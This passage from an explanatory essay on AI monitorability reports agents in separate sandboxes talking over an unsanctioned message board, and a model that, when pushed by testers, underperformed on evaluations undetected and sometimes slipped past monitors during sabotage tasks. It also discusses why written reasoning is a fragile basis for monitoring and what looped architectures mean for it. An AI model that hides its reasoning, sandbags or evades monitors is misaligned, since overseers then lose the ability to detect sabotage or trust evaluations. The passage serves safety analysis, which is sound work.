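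His other conditions require limits on what the systems can observe and communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026; Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. A designer who relies on agents being isolated therefore has to look for communication routes outside the design, much as Thompson had to look beyond the wiring of his circuit.

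### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model uses this text as input when it continues, so the text serves as an interface between earlier and later parts of the same computation. People can read the text, unlike the lists of numbers inside the network, and developers use automated monitors to search it for signs of deception or sabotage.

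No specification requires a model's written reasoning to contain everything that influences its answer. If training rewards only good answers, the reasoning has to help the model reach them, but it doesn't have to be complete or easy for a person to follow. Ought's warning about training parts together applies here too. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper describing written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

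OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while performing certain sabotage tasks.

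OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade its monitors. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This makes sense if a model can do a short calculation internally but has to write down the intermediate results of a long one. OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the system that raised the flags relied on written reasoning, some of the decrease could be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to spot.

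Models may also become able to do more reasoning without writing it down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes concern about Astra's reported use of a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers several times, so that the model can do more of its work between one written word and the next. Several safety experts cited by Fortune were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. A useful standard would have to include tests in which models try to hide what they are doing, because readable reasoning can still leave out the part that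 matters.
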